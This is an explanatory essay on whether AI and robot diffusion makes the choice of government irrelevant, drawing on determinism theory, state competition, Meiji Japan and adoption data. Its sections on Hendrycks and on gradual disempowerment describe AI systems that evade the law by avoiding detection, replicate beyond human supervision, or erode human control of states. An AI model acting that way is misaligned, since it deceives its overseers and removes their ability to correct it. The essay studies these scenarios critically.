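# Does the Spread of AI and Robots Make the Choice of Government Irrelevant?

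## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots may eventually do most of the work that people do now. One argument is that the choice of government makes no difference to how this turns out, because the machines will spread regardless of what populations want and competition will sweep aside any country that chooses a less competitive course. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

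A governance system is the set of institutions a country uses to make binding decisions. It includes the type of regime, the laws on technology and the rules for sharing income, and a claim that is true of one of these may not be true of another. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to other users and countries.

### The argument as its defenders put it

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) set out the claim in full in *The future of AI is already written*. They are founders of Mechanize, a company that works towards full automation, meaning that machines can do practically all work better or more cheaply than people. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". Barriers can delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. They base this view on physical limits and economic incentives. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones,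 so people have little control over the order of discovery, and that once an invention comes within reach somebody makes it, often several people at once.

For AI, the claim depends mostly on incentives. Since a machine could in principle perform any task, the three expect AI to raise productivity almost everywhere, and they conclude that a nation that declines to adopt it will quickly fall far behind. They also reject the compromise of building only tools that assist workers, because they think AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that helps them in the long run. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

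They limit the thesis to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and even there they grant that "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible". But they rule out going without such a technology permanently. They write almost nothing about government, apart from a related remark that certain social structures, like certain technologies, must emerge at given stages of development whatever a culture chooses. Anyone who concludes that governance is irrelevant takes that remark much further than they do.

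The argument from competition is older than today's AI industry. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought no one could prevent it. Even if every government understood and feared the threat, the work would continue, because advances in automation bring such an economic and military edge that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". But he added that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions and so make the result less hostile to people.

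In current policy debate, opponents of pausing AI development use the same reasoning. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which criticizes this argument, summarizes it as the claim that if one side stops and the other does not, the other wins everything. Its example is a 2025 warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish a strong forecast, that AI will inevitably bring radical transformation, from a weak one, that it is likely to. Only the strong forecast could make the choice of government irrelevant. Even if competition prevented governments from changing the outcome nine times in ten, the tenth case would be reason enough to choose carefully. Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in the forecast adds to competitive pressure, because people who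 expect the first mover to win will race to be first. Some of the pressure the argument describes may therefore come from the number of people who accept the argument.

### Marx's mill and Heilbroner's commissar

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate on determinism to a remark by Karl Marx. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you "society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". He reasoned that people who acquire new productive forces change how they earn their living, and with it all their social relations. Read literally, this means that a society's machinery determines who rules it. Scholars still dispute whether Marx held such a mechanical view, and in the same passage he insists that people produce their social relations just as they produce linen.

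In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) treated the remark as a hypothesis and divided it into two parts. He first asked whether technology follows a fixed sequence. He believed it does, and offered three pieces of evidence, which he called suggestive but well short of proof: different people often make the same invention at about the same time, technology advances without great leaps, and its general course seems predictable. He also gave reasons to expect a sequence. To build a useful steam engine, for example, a society needs some knowledge of steam, foundries that can cast large iron cylinders accurately, and enough capital to support such specialised trades.

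Heilbroner also asked whether a given technology imposes a given kind of society, and his answer was more guarded. He argued that machinery determines what workforce and supervision production requires, but not who owns the factory. The Soviet Union called itself socialist, yet its technical base resembled that of old-fashioned capitalism. Heilbroner remarked that Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He expected the society of the computer to bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but would not say whether it would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar". He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase from the philosopher William James.

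Heilbroner also thought that technological determinism was a problem specific to one historical period. In his view, technology seems like an outside force when markets, or a socialism focused on maximum output, have unleashed technical change but the agencies for guiding it are still rudimentary. If he was right, technology's influence on a society depends partly on that society's institutions, and stronger public control could reduce it.

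Most specialists have since moved further from the literal reading of Marx. Smith reports that historians who study the origins of technologies generally regard them as social products that democracies can control. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, go further, writing that the field of science and technology studies has conclusively rejected technological determinism, which they define as the idea that technology alone shapes society. The argument from competition needs only a weaker thesis. A society may shape its machines in every detail and still suffer heavily for shaping them differently from its rivals, so rejecting the strict thesis does not refute the weaker one.

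### Five premises

For the choice of government to be irrelevant, it is not enough that AI brings an advantage. Five things have to be true together:

1. The technology spreads to every country able to use it.
2. Full use of it brings a large advantage in wealth or military power.
3. Rivals conquer or coerce a country that holds back, or force it to copy them.
4. The pressure leaves only one viable way of governing, or else makes the differences between governments ineffective.
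5. Countries can neither suspend the pressure by agreement nor outlast it.

An argument with this many premises is weaker than it sounds. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all of them together only about a 33% chance. However, most defenders hold weaker conclusions, which can be true even if one premise is false.

The premise is about how technology spreads, but much of the evidence that Barnett and colleagues offer is about invention. When two engineers on different continents discover the same process in the same year, we learn something about discovery, but not how many countries will use the process or how soon. Drago, who co-founded an AI company that builds tools for individual users, makes this distinction in a reply, *Technocalvinism*, and adds that a forecast of eventual spread can never be proved wrong because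 there is always more time to wait. To be testable, the premise must specify a period within which the technology will spread.

Drago also objects to how the thesis treats the size of a technology's advantage. Barnett and colleagues first write that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, and later confine the thesis to technologies with a decisive advantage. If the only sign of a decisive advantage is that the technology arrived, no case could count against the thesis, because any technology people managed to do without would turn out not to have had one. This warning is sound but not quite fair to the original, because Barnett and colleagues do supply one test that someone could apply beforehand, which is whether a substitute exists that works about as well and costs little more. They use this test to explain why societies could restrict nuclear power,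 which coal and gas can replace, and why many states built nuclear weapons, which nothing replaces. A fair test of the premise would measure a technology's advantage before looking at the record of resistance to it.

Falling behind is also milder than being conquered or forced to imitate other countries. Barnett and colleagues predict that a country without AI will become relatively poor, but a relatively poor country can keep its borders and laws for a long time. Whether its neighbours will let it depends on military and economic competition between states, which the productivity argument does not cover.

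The premise about ways of governing turns a thesis about machines into one about politics, and it contains two different ideas. The first is that competition might leave only one form of government standing. The second is that countries might keep their different constitutions and parties, but competition would force them all to adopt the same policies. If different forms of government survive, the first idea is wrong, but the second could still be right. Neither idea follows simply from robots being useful, since two countries could run identical factories and tax the owners at very different rates.

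Agreement and endurance come last because either can make the claim fail even if the earlier conditions hold. If rivals agree to hold back and can check on one another, there is no longer a penalty for holding back. A country that can bear the penalty until the race ends may keep its own institutions.

### Four things that "irrelevant" can mean

People who call the choice of government irrelevant may be thinking of any of four questions: whether the technology arrives, when it arrives, who benefits from it, and who rules afterwards. The claim is much stronger for some of these than for others.

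The claim is strongest when it concerns whether advanced AI will arrive. Vinge and Barnett and colleagues both argue that no single country can prevent the world from acquiring it by refusing to build it. Their arguments don't require democracies and dictatorships to become more alike, only that enough of them want the technology.

The defenders concede that people can affect when full automation arrives. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. They urge haste because full automation could bring cures that greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people now alive, and anyone who died before a delayed cure arrived would miss that benefit. Drago objects that people who truly believed their cause inevitable would not need to work for it. That goes too far, because one can regard an outcome as certain and still want it sooner.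 But urging haste makes sense only if human decisions affect the date, and those decisions include laws on technology.

How a change happens can matter as much as when it happens. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist replies to the Mechanize essay with the example of the British Empire, which the writer thinks was bound to break up. The United States won its independence quickly, Canada and Australia gained theirs slowly and peacefully, and India's came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and the displacement of millions. All four ended up outside British rule, but India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours, and the writer traces the unusually strong American protection of free speech to priorities of the 1780s. The analogy proves nothing about AI, but it shows how a correct forecast of the end point can leave out most of what the people concerned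 cared about.

The claim conflicts most with its own supporters' views on the question of who benefits. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Matthew Barnett guessed that there was roughly a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and two in three within 100. People in such an economy would have to live on property, charity or public money. In a post that Drago also quotes, Mechanize predicts that the wealth will still be widely shared, citing the progressive income tax and large welfare budgets of high-income countries. These rules for sharing income are part of a governance system. Mechanize might answer that they will persist because the rich lack the power to abolish them, but that would be a prediction about politics, and evidence from high-income countries does not show that it holds under every kind of government. *Water Above the Ocean*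 draws a darker conclusion from similar premises. It argues that when governments no longer depend on their citizens' labour, a good life for those citizens depends on the kindness of rulers or on the power of a population that does no economically valuable work, and that neither is reliable.

On a literal reading, Marx held that technology determines who rules, while Heilbroner left that question open. Calling the choice of government irrelevant to who rules requires the strong claim that competition eliminates all but one form of government. The case for automation does not establish this, because someone can accept everything Barnett and colleagues write about robots and room-cleaning and have no view on whether the countries that own the robots will hold elections.

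### Why a punished choice is not an irrelevant one

A choice is irrelevant to an outcome if the outcome would be the same whatever was chosen. The argument from competition assumes nearly the opposite, that a country will suffer if it chooses badly. The more it would suffer, the more the choice matters to it, so if refusing AI would ruin a country, whether to refuse is among the most important decisions it will ever make.

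Severe penalties make choices predictable, and a predictable choice can be confused with one that doesn't matter. Nearly everyone hands over their wallet to an armed robber, but it still matters to the victim whether they comply. Similarly, competition might make it almost certain that governments will adopt AI, but it would still matter whether they do.

The choice of government could still be irrelevant for the world as a whole. In an invented example with ten countries of equal size, each country that adopts the machines increases its output eightfold over a generation, while a country that refuses only doubles its output. If one country refuses, it ends up 75 per cent poorer than it would have been, but world output is only 7.5 per cent lower. That loss is easy to miss at the world level, though it greatly changes how people in that country live. If five countries refuse, world output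 is 37.5 per cent lower, so the choice matters for the world as a whole too.

Even the worldwide version of the claim holds only if other countries make up for whatever any one country leaves undone. That is plausible when a small state refuses the technology, but much less plausible when a leading developer does, or a group of such countries acting together. The claim also covers only the choice between adopting and refusing. Someone would still have to show that competition puts a country at a disadvantage if it adopts the technology but its voters choose a different tax on robots or a different limit on surveillance.

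## How could competition overrule what a population chooses?

If competition settles even a country's robot taxes and surveillance laws, some chain of events must lead from the country's choice to a loss its people cannot or will not bear. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed such a mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015).

### Dafoe's theory

When Dafoe wrote, scholars mostly used "technological determinism" to criticise other people's work. He wanted to turn it into a usable theory, and began by defining "technology" broadly to include techniques and organised systems as well as machines. A railway, for example, includes its timetable and signalling rules along with its track. Technology and institutions therefore develop together, and countries compete with combinations of the two.

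Dafoe treats technological determinism as a range of claims, some stronger than others, about how far technology develops by its own logic and how strongly it shapes the societies that use it. For example, someone might think that an electricity grid becomes very hard to redesign once millions of people depend on it, without thinking that history had to produce that grid. A determinist in Dafoe's sense gives such tendencies more weight than critics do, but can still accept that people make choices.

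He also thinks that determinists and their opponents, the constructivists, can both be right, because they often work at different scales. Constructivists explain technologies by the interests and ideas of the groups involved. A historian who follows one firm for five years will see engineers quarrel and customers reject designs, and can easily imagine a different result. But a comparison of dozens of states over three centuries shows that nearly all of them ended up with railways, standing armies and statistical offices.

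Convergence on that scale could have a harmless cause, since people everywhere may simply want the same things. Dafoe's explanation, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, is less comfortable. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Societies try different combinations of technology and institutions, for all sorts of reasons.
2. Some combinations produce more wealth or military power than others.
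3. Societies compete, so one society's gain in power can cost another its territory, trade or independence.
4. Societies with weaker combinations shrink, come under foreign control or copy the stronger ones.
5. Over time the combinations that remain are the ones that compete well, whether or not people wanted them.

A society can still choose an uncompetitive course. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises Dafoe's view that everyone may be free to make such choices locally and for a time, while competition constrains the result at a large scale.

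The theory depends heavily on the third step, which Dafoe presents as a special case of the more general idea that many pressures select which combinations spread. Consumer taste and professional fashion could also select them, and where they do, the constructivists have the better account. How far technology determines society would then depend on how severe military and economic competition is.

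That severity seems to vary. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two hundred years of technology adoption, finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated among states. It also links government policies that promote adoption to worries about rising competition. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it suggests that governments have more room to delay when one or two powers dominate. The evidence concerns the speed of adoption and doesn't cover forms of government.

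### Four channels of pressure

Dafoe's fourth step covers several processes, which need different conditions and work at different speeds.

A rival can conquer or coerce a country only if it has military superiority it can use and expects to gain more than it loses. Allies, nuclear weapons or distance can remove either condition. When both conditions hold, a war or an ultimatum can change a country's course within weeks. Coercion also lets outsiders choose another country's government, as the Soviet Union did when it sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Conquest of whole states has been rare since 1945.

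Economic decline is usually slower. If two countries start out equally rich and one grows at 2 per cent a year while the other grows at 4 per cent, the slower one takes about 36 years to fall to half the other's income. If full automation let the faster country grow at 20 per cent, this would take a little over four years. The slower country would still be getting richer. Its relative decline would force a change of policy only if it led to something else, such as a defence budget too small to deter anyone or voters who resent what their neighbours can afford.

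Capital and skilled people can leave only if borders are open and they have somewhere better to go. Money can move in an afternoon, but rebuilding a chip factory elsewhere takes years. Governments can also stop people and capital from leaving, though this harms their citizens. Roughly three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and few got out afterwards. Under full automation, losing engineers would matter less because machines could do their work, but losing the machines' owners would probably matter more.

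Emulation can begin before a government suffers any of these losses. The government only has to expect one, know what to copy and have enough power at home to copy it. The best-known account comes from Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded the neorealist school of international relations. Waltz reasoned that, because no authority stands above states, each has to provide for its own security. States that ignore their rivals' successful methods endanger themselves, so he expected rivals to grow more alike. For example, other armies copied the Prussian general staff after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870–71.

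Waltz did not think this pressure fixed what any state would do. A government can ignore it and suffer the consequences. He also deliberately left a country's form of government out of his theory, which therefore gives a reason to expect similar armies but not similar constitutions. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), a conference paper, reports that democracies and autocracies responded differently to military pressure after 1945. Democracies with strong allies cut taxes in the short term and shifted spending towards social programmes, and their taxes rose only in the long run. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes at once but failed to build lasting fiscal institutions. The allies presumably relieved some of the pressure, so states facing a rival alone might have had less choice.

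States can copy an institution much faster than it first developed. In Europe, the sovereign territorial state replaced other forms of organisation, such as leagues of trading cities. The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, attributes part of the territorial state's success to economic rationalisation, including common weights and measures, which went together with a greater capacity for war. In *War, Trade, and State Formation*, he adds that the European model then spread to the rest of the world under outside pressure, and far faster than it had developed in Europe.

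But governments can copy the wrong thing or respond to a threat that does not exist. Fisher and Severini warn that belief in an AI race helps cause one, and their warning applies mainly to this channel.

### Are states subject to natural selection?

The idea that competition displaces uncompetitive countries resembles natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for selection, which *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) restates in general terms. Individuals must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes, so they could in principle apply to states.

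Hendrycks connects the conditions to the Price equation, a formula for how the average value of a trait changes in a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, z̄ its average, w the number of successors each individual leaves and w̄ the average of w. The first term measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures how the trait changes between an individual and its own successors.

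When applied to states, the first term measures the change caused by eliminating states, and the second measures the change caused by states copying one another. Suppose that five of ten states have automated their armies, so the average is 50 per cent. If rivals destroy two of the other five, the average among the eight survivors rises to 62.5 per cent, entirely through the first term. If all ten survive and two governments copy their rivals, the average rises to 70 per cent, entirely through the second. The second world looks more uniform, even though the whole change came from decisions by two governments.

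The world's roughly 200 states meet Lewontin's conditions only loosely. They vary, and their laws and constitutions often last for generations. They also differ greatly in wealth and power, but much less in whether they survive. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, class empires and human societies as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. They also consider, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whether success depends on an individual's own characteristics. A state's success often depends on oil, geography or allies. Luxembourg, for example, has survived more because of its neighbours and allies than because of its constitution.

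There are so few states, and luck affects their survival so much, that elimination selects institutions only crudely. It would take many rounds of elimination to separate the effect of a good tax system from that of a favorable coastline, and the technology would have changed long before then. Most convergence among modern states must therefore come from governments copying one another. This depends on what governments notice, believe and are able to carry out, all of which vary with the governance system.

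### Hendrycks on selection among AIs

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, is mainly concerned with competition among AI systems. He thinks they will easily meet Lewontin's conditions. Companies and armies will want different agents for different jobs, which supplies variation. Developers build new systems from old ones, or at least reuse designs and data, which is enough for retention. People will also copy the agents that are useful, or appear to be, more than the rest.

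Hendrycks then argues that this process favours selfish systems, meaning ones that spread themselves at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. In one of his examples, one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous company tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second company's AI has more options, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. He argues that companies and countries that resist handing over decisions "will simply be outcompeted", and that even the winners may dislike the result, since they too lose control of the systems they relied on to win. He allows that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the process.

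Boudry and Friederich raise the most serious objection. They argue that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions also cover breeding, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. The result depends on who controls reproduction. When they wrote, people decided which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, so developers could select against selfishness. Competition need not prevent this. Aviation became safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers cared about safety and regulators demanded it. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army might breed systems for lethality. They also agree that AIs that copied themselves and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

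The objection weakens Hendrycks's conclusion that selfish AI is the natural result, but the outcome still depends on what competition makes the breeders want. An airline passenger has a strong reason to pay for safety because he would die in the same crash as the crew, but a general who fears losing a war may accept risks that fall mostly on other people.

Two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, have since raised a different difficulty in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. A summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, argues that even breeding might not stay safe, because developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode human control, whereas farmers selected animals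 for traits that had no effect on it. Boudry responded in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the dangerous scenario is further off than the three suggest. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the threatened harm is serious or irreversible.

None of this establishes how strong selection would have to be to defeat deliberate control. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments where a formal model would have been more useful, and noted that biology and economics have many such models.

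The breeding analogy also fits states less well than it fits AI systems, because nobody decides which countries may flourish. Strong states do something similar, though, when they protect the borders of weak ones.

### How states could hand over power that nobody wants to lose

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over their governments without any AI seizing power. They identify three incentives for states to hand their functions to AI:

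- **Geopolitical competition:** a state that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that gives more power to AI.
- **Administrative efficiency:** AI systems can work continuously, apply policies more consistently and eventually cost less than officials.
- **Tighter control:** AI systems, if rulers can control them, do not take bribes, build up rival centres of power or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

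Each step in handing decisions to AI can look sensible to the people who take it. A ministry might ask an AI system to draft rules, then let it apply them, and later find that no official understands them well enough to object. Meanwhile the government comes to depend less on its citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which may also affect what kind of regime survives.

An invented game shows how competition could produce a result that neither side wants. Two rival states score each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both keep people in charge, each gets 3. If both hand control to AI, each gets 2, because neither gains on the other and both populations lose influence. If only one hands over control, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each state therefore scores higher by handing over control, no matter what its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps people in charge,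 and 2 instead of 1 if the rival hands over control too. Both states end up with 2 when they could have had 3, even if every voter in both countries preferred to keep people in charge.

However, the trap depends on how large AI's advantage is, just as the productivity argument did. If AI did an official's job poorly, so that a state handing over alone got only 2.5, two states that began with people in charge would have no reason to change.

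Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their institutions responsive, the strongest economies may belong to the states with the most disempowered populations. They therefore expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them. They also cite *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), in which Morgan MacInnes and others argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

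They argue from incentives and give no example of a state that rivals displaced because it kept human officials. Only one of the three incentives comes from competition between states. A world government would also want cheaper administration, and a ruler with no foreign enemies might still want police who never disobey. These two incentives would survive an international agreement, but they leave domestic institutions more choice. A parliament can decide to pay for human judges and can refuse a president an automated police force. How much relative power a country loses by keeping people depends on the function, so it might automate its factories and air defences while keeping people in its courts.

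### Japan from Perry to the constitution

Japan is a good test of how much outside pressure determines a country's government, because the pressure was severe and in under forty years Japan changed almost everything about how it was governed.

From the 1630s the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, restricted foreign trade to a few channels, such as the Dutch post at Nagasaki, and forbade their subjects to go abroad. The policy lasted more than two centuries, in part because no foreign power tried hard enough to break it. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and a letter from the American president asking for relations and access to ports, and he promised to come back for an answer.

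The shogunate knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and it had no navy that could resist. When Perry returned in 1854 with a larger fleet, the shogunate signed a treaty that opened two ports. Treaties with several powers in 1858 opened more ports, limited Japan's tariffs and let foreign consuls try their own citizens. Coercion ended Japan's seclusion within a few years, without a war.

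Emulation took longer and came about through domestic politics. Leaders in the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū at first wanted to expel the foreigners. After British ships bombarded Kagoshima in 1863 and a four-nation fleet attacked Shimonoseki in 1864, they concentrated on acquiring Western weapons. In 1868 their coalition overthrew the shogunate in the name of the Meiji emperor. The new government abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription and a new land tax in 1873, and ended the samurai's hereditary stipends in 1876. Yamamura, in *Success Illgotten?*, argues that the government's arsenals and shipyards, and later its wars with China and Russia, did much to import and spread foreign technology.

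Japan probably could not have stayed independent for long without a modern army and navy and the taxes to pay for them. To that extent foreign pressure set the agenda, but it did not guarantee that a government would respond well. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan modernised its state while Qing China, which also faced Western fleets, failed. They note that states differ in their ability to adopt best practices and, as their title suggests, attach importance to what elites believe. Russia also reformed under pressure, freeing its serfs after losing the Crimean War, but left much of the old rural order in place and had revolutions in 1905 and 1917.

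The Meiji reformers could also choose what to copy. They modelled their navy on Britain's, and their army first on France's and then on Germany's. Domestic resistance still had some influence on policy. After rural protests, the government cut the land tax in 1877 from 3 to 2.5 per cent of the land's assessed value.

Japan's constitution was a choice of this kind. In 1881 the minister Ōkuma Shigenobu proposed moving soon to a British-style government, with a cabinet that answered to parliament. Itō Hirobumi and his allies preferred a stronger monarchy, modeled on Prussia's, and forced Ōkuma out. The constitution of 1889 made ministers responsible to the emperor and gave the cabinet no command over the army and navy. Only about one person in a hundred could vote in the first election.

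Foreign powers influenced the legal reforms because they wanted Western-style courts and codes before they would give up their treaty privileges. But Britain, the strongest of them, would probably have been at least as satisfied with Ōkuma's plan as with Itō's. Siam, which signed similar treaties and also built a centralised state, remained an absolute monarchy until 1932.

Ordinary Japanese had almost no say in any of this, so their own rulers, as well as foreign navies, overruled them. Under the settlement they received, the armed forces answered to the emperor and not to the cabinet. As a result, army leaders in the 1930s could defy civilian ministers and bring down governments they disliked, a power that Ōkuma's proposal might have denied them.

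## How fast and how evenly do AI and robots spread?

Japan acquired Western machinery within a generation of Perry's arrival. Most countries waited far longer for most inventions. The economist Diego Comin and his co-authors have measured these delays.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, covered 25 technologies in 139 countries. They estimated separately how long a technology takes to reach a country after its invention (the adoption lag) and how widely the country uses it once it has arrived (the intensity of use).

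Both estimates come from the same curves. For telephones, each country's curve shows the logarithm of the ratio of telephone lines to national income over time. It climbs steeply at first and then flattens, with much the same shape everywhere. If telephones arrived late, the whole curve sits further to the right, and the horizontal distance gives the adoption lag. If the country uses them little, the curve sits lower, and the vertical distance gives the intensity of use. The curves already allow for income, so low intensity doesn't just reflect a poor country buying less of everything.

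The technologies that Comin and Mestieri studied took an average of 42 years after invention to reach a country, ranging from 130 years for cotton spindles to 6 for the internet. This lag shortened everywhere, and fastest outside the West. By their fitted trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country (they count Japan as Western) and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For a technology invented in 1970, the lags are about 12 and 16 years.

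The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. Non-Western countries average 47 per cent of the Western level, and the trend line falls from about 55 per cent for a technology invented in 1820 to 26 per cent for one invented in 1970. These percentages reflect the effect on productivity, so the gap in the number of machines is larger.

This second trend accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and digital technologies have done better than it would suggest. The average country in the sample reaches 55 per cent of the Western level for personal computers and 47 per cent for the internet, but only 30 per cent for tractors and 27 per cent for cars. AI software might therefore spread more like the internet, and robots more like tractors.

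Uneven use of technology has had large effects on income. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri used a growth model to account for about three quarters of that widening, based on how late technologies arrived in each country and how widely they were used. Late arrival explained much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and weaker use explained much of it in the twentieth. They don't try to explain why use diverged. Their model includes a term for obstacles to a particular technology, which could represent interest groups that get the state to restrict it, or a shortage of roads or credit, and they leave open which of these matters most.

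Drago complained that a forecast of eventual spread has no deadline. These estimates give a rough one, because major technologies invented in the late twentieth century reached most countries in the sample within about twenty years. However, Comin and Mestieri chose technologies with good data from both rich and poor countries, which favours technologies that spread. Inventions that only a few countries took up are missing, so the sample cannot show that every useful technology reaches everyone.

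Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, add that adoption of a typical technology varies across countries about five times as much as income per person does. Latecomers catch up on any given technology at around 4 per cent a year, which would halve the gap in about 17 years. Comin and Mestieri's finding that gaps have widened compares newer technologies with older ones, so both results can hold. *Five Facts* also reports that countries rank in much the same order whatever the technology. Something about the countries, and not only the technology, must therefore affect adoption, though the ranking does not show whether it is wealth, schooling or government.

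### Ding on diffusion and national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the difference between having a technology and using it widely explains the rise and fall of great powers. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. In his view, most of the gain from such a technology comes over decades, as ordinary firms throughout the economy learn to use it, so the country that spreads it most widely overtakes its rivals even if it did not invent it. A common view is instead that a country gets ahead by inventing the technology, or by dominating the new industry that makes it, and collecting the profits while its lead lasts.

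What governs the spread, in his account, is "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, training programmes and technical standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers and connect them with researchers and firms. He tests this on three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, Britain had no clear lead over France in science, but it had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery.
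- In the second, Germany led in chemicals, yet the United States became the dominant industrial economy, helped by broad training in mechanical engineering and by standardised machine parts.
- In the third, Japan overtook American firms in memory chips and consumer electronics during the 1980s. Many people expected it to become the leading economic power, but computers spread more widely through American industry, and American universities trained far more people to program them.

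If Ding is right, two countries with the same machines can end up with very different amounts of power because one trained its workforce better. Good training systems don't require a particular type of regime, since both democracies and dictatorships have built them. But governments pay for these systems and set their rules, so domestic policy affects a country's place in the competition, even if nothing could have kept the technology out.

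Ding expects the United States to do better than China at spreading AI. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an introduction to an interview with him, his research found that China is much weaker at spreading technology than most accounts assume.

Three revolutions are a small sample, and each result could have other explanations, such as the size of the American market. AI may also fit the theory worse than electricity did. Engineers had to be trained to redesign factories around electric motors, but AI systems already write software and can help fit themselves into a firm's work, which makes engineers less of a bottleneck. Still, the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as constraints on AI use, and better software can relieve only some of them.

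### Who uses AI in 2026

The widest international comparison comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put that share at 17.8 per cent worldwide and 31.3 per cent in the United States. Microsoft published its second-quarter figures in September, and they were reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026) and in Thai in RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). The world figure rose to 18.8 per cent. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 per cent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 per cent. South Korea reached 40.6 per cent, and the United States ranked 21st with 33.0 per cent.

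The American position supports Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and using it, since U.S. companies built many of the leading models. It is less consistent with his forecast that the country will be good at diffusion. But Microsoft counts everyone who used a chatbot during the period, while Ding's theory is about skilled people applying the technology throughout industry.

The countries at the top have little in common politically. The Emirates are a federation of monarchies, and one party has governed Singapore since before its independence. Ireland, France and Norway, all democracies, are close to 50 per cent. A country's type of government does not seem to determine how readily its people take up AI, at least at this early stage.

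Microsoft warns of a widening divide in AI use between the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* puts adoption in the second half of 2025 at 24.7 per cent in the North and 14.1 per cent in the South. By the second quarter of 2026 the figures were 28.8 and 16.2 per cent, so the gap had grown from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points. The ratio between them rose only from 1.75 to 1.78. Adoption is growing at similar proportional rates in both groups, and the gap in percentage points is widening because the North started higher. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) attributes the divide to unequal access to the internet, basic digital skills and electricity.

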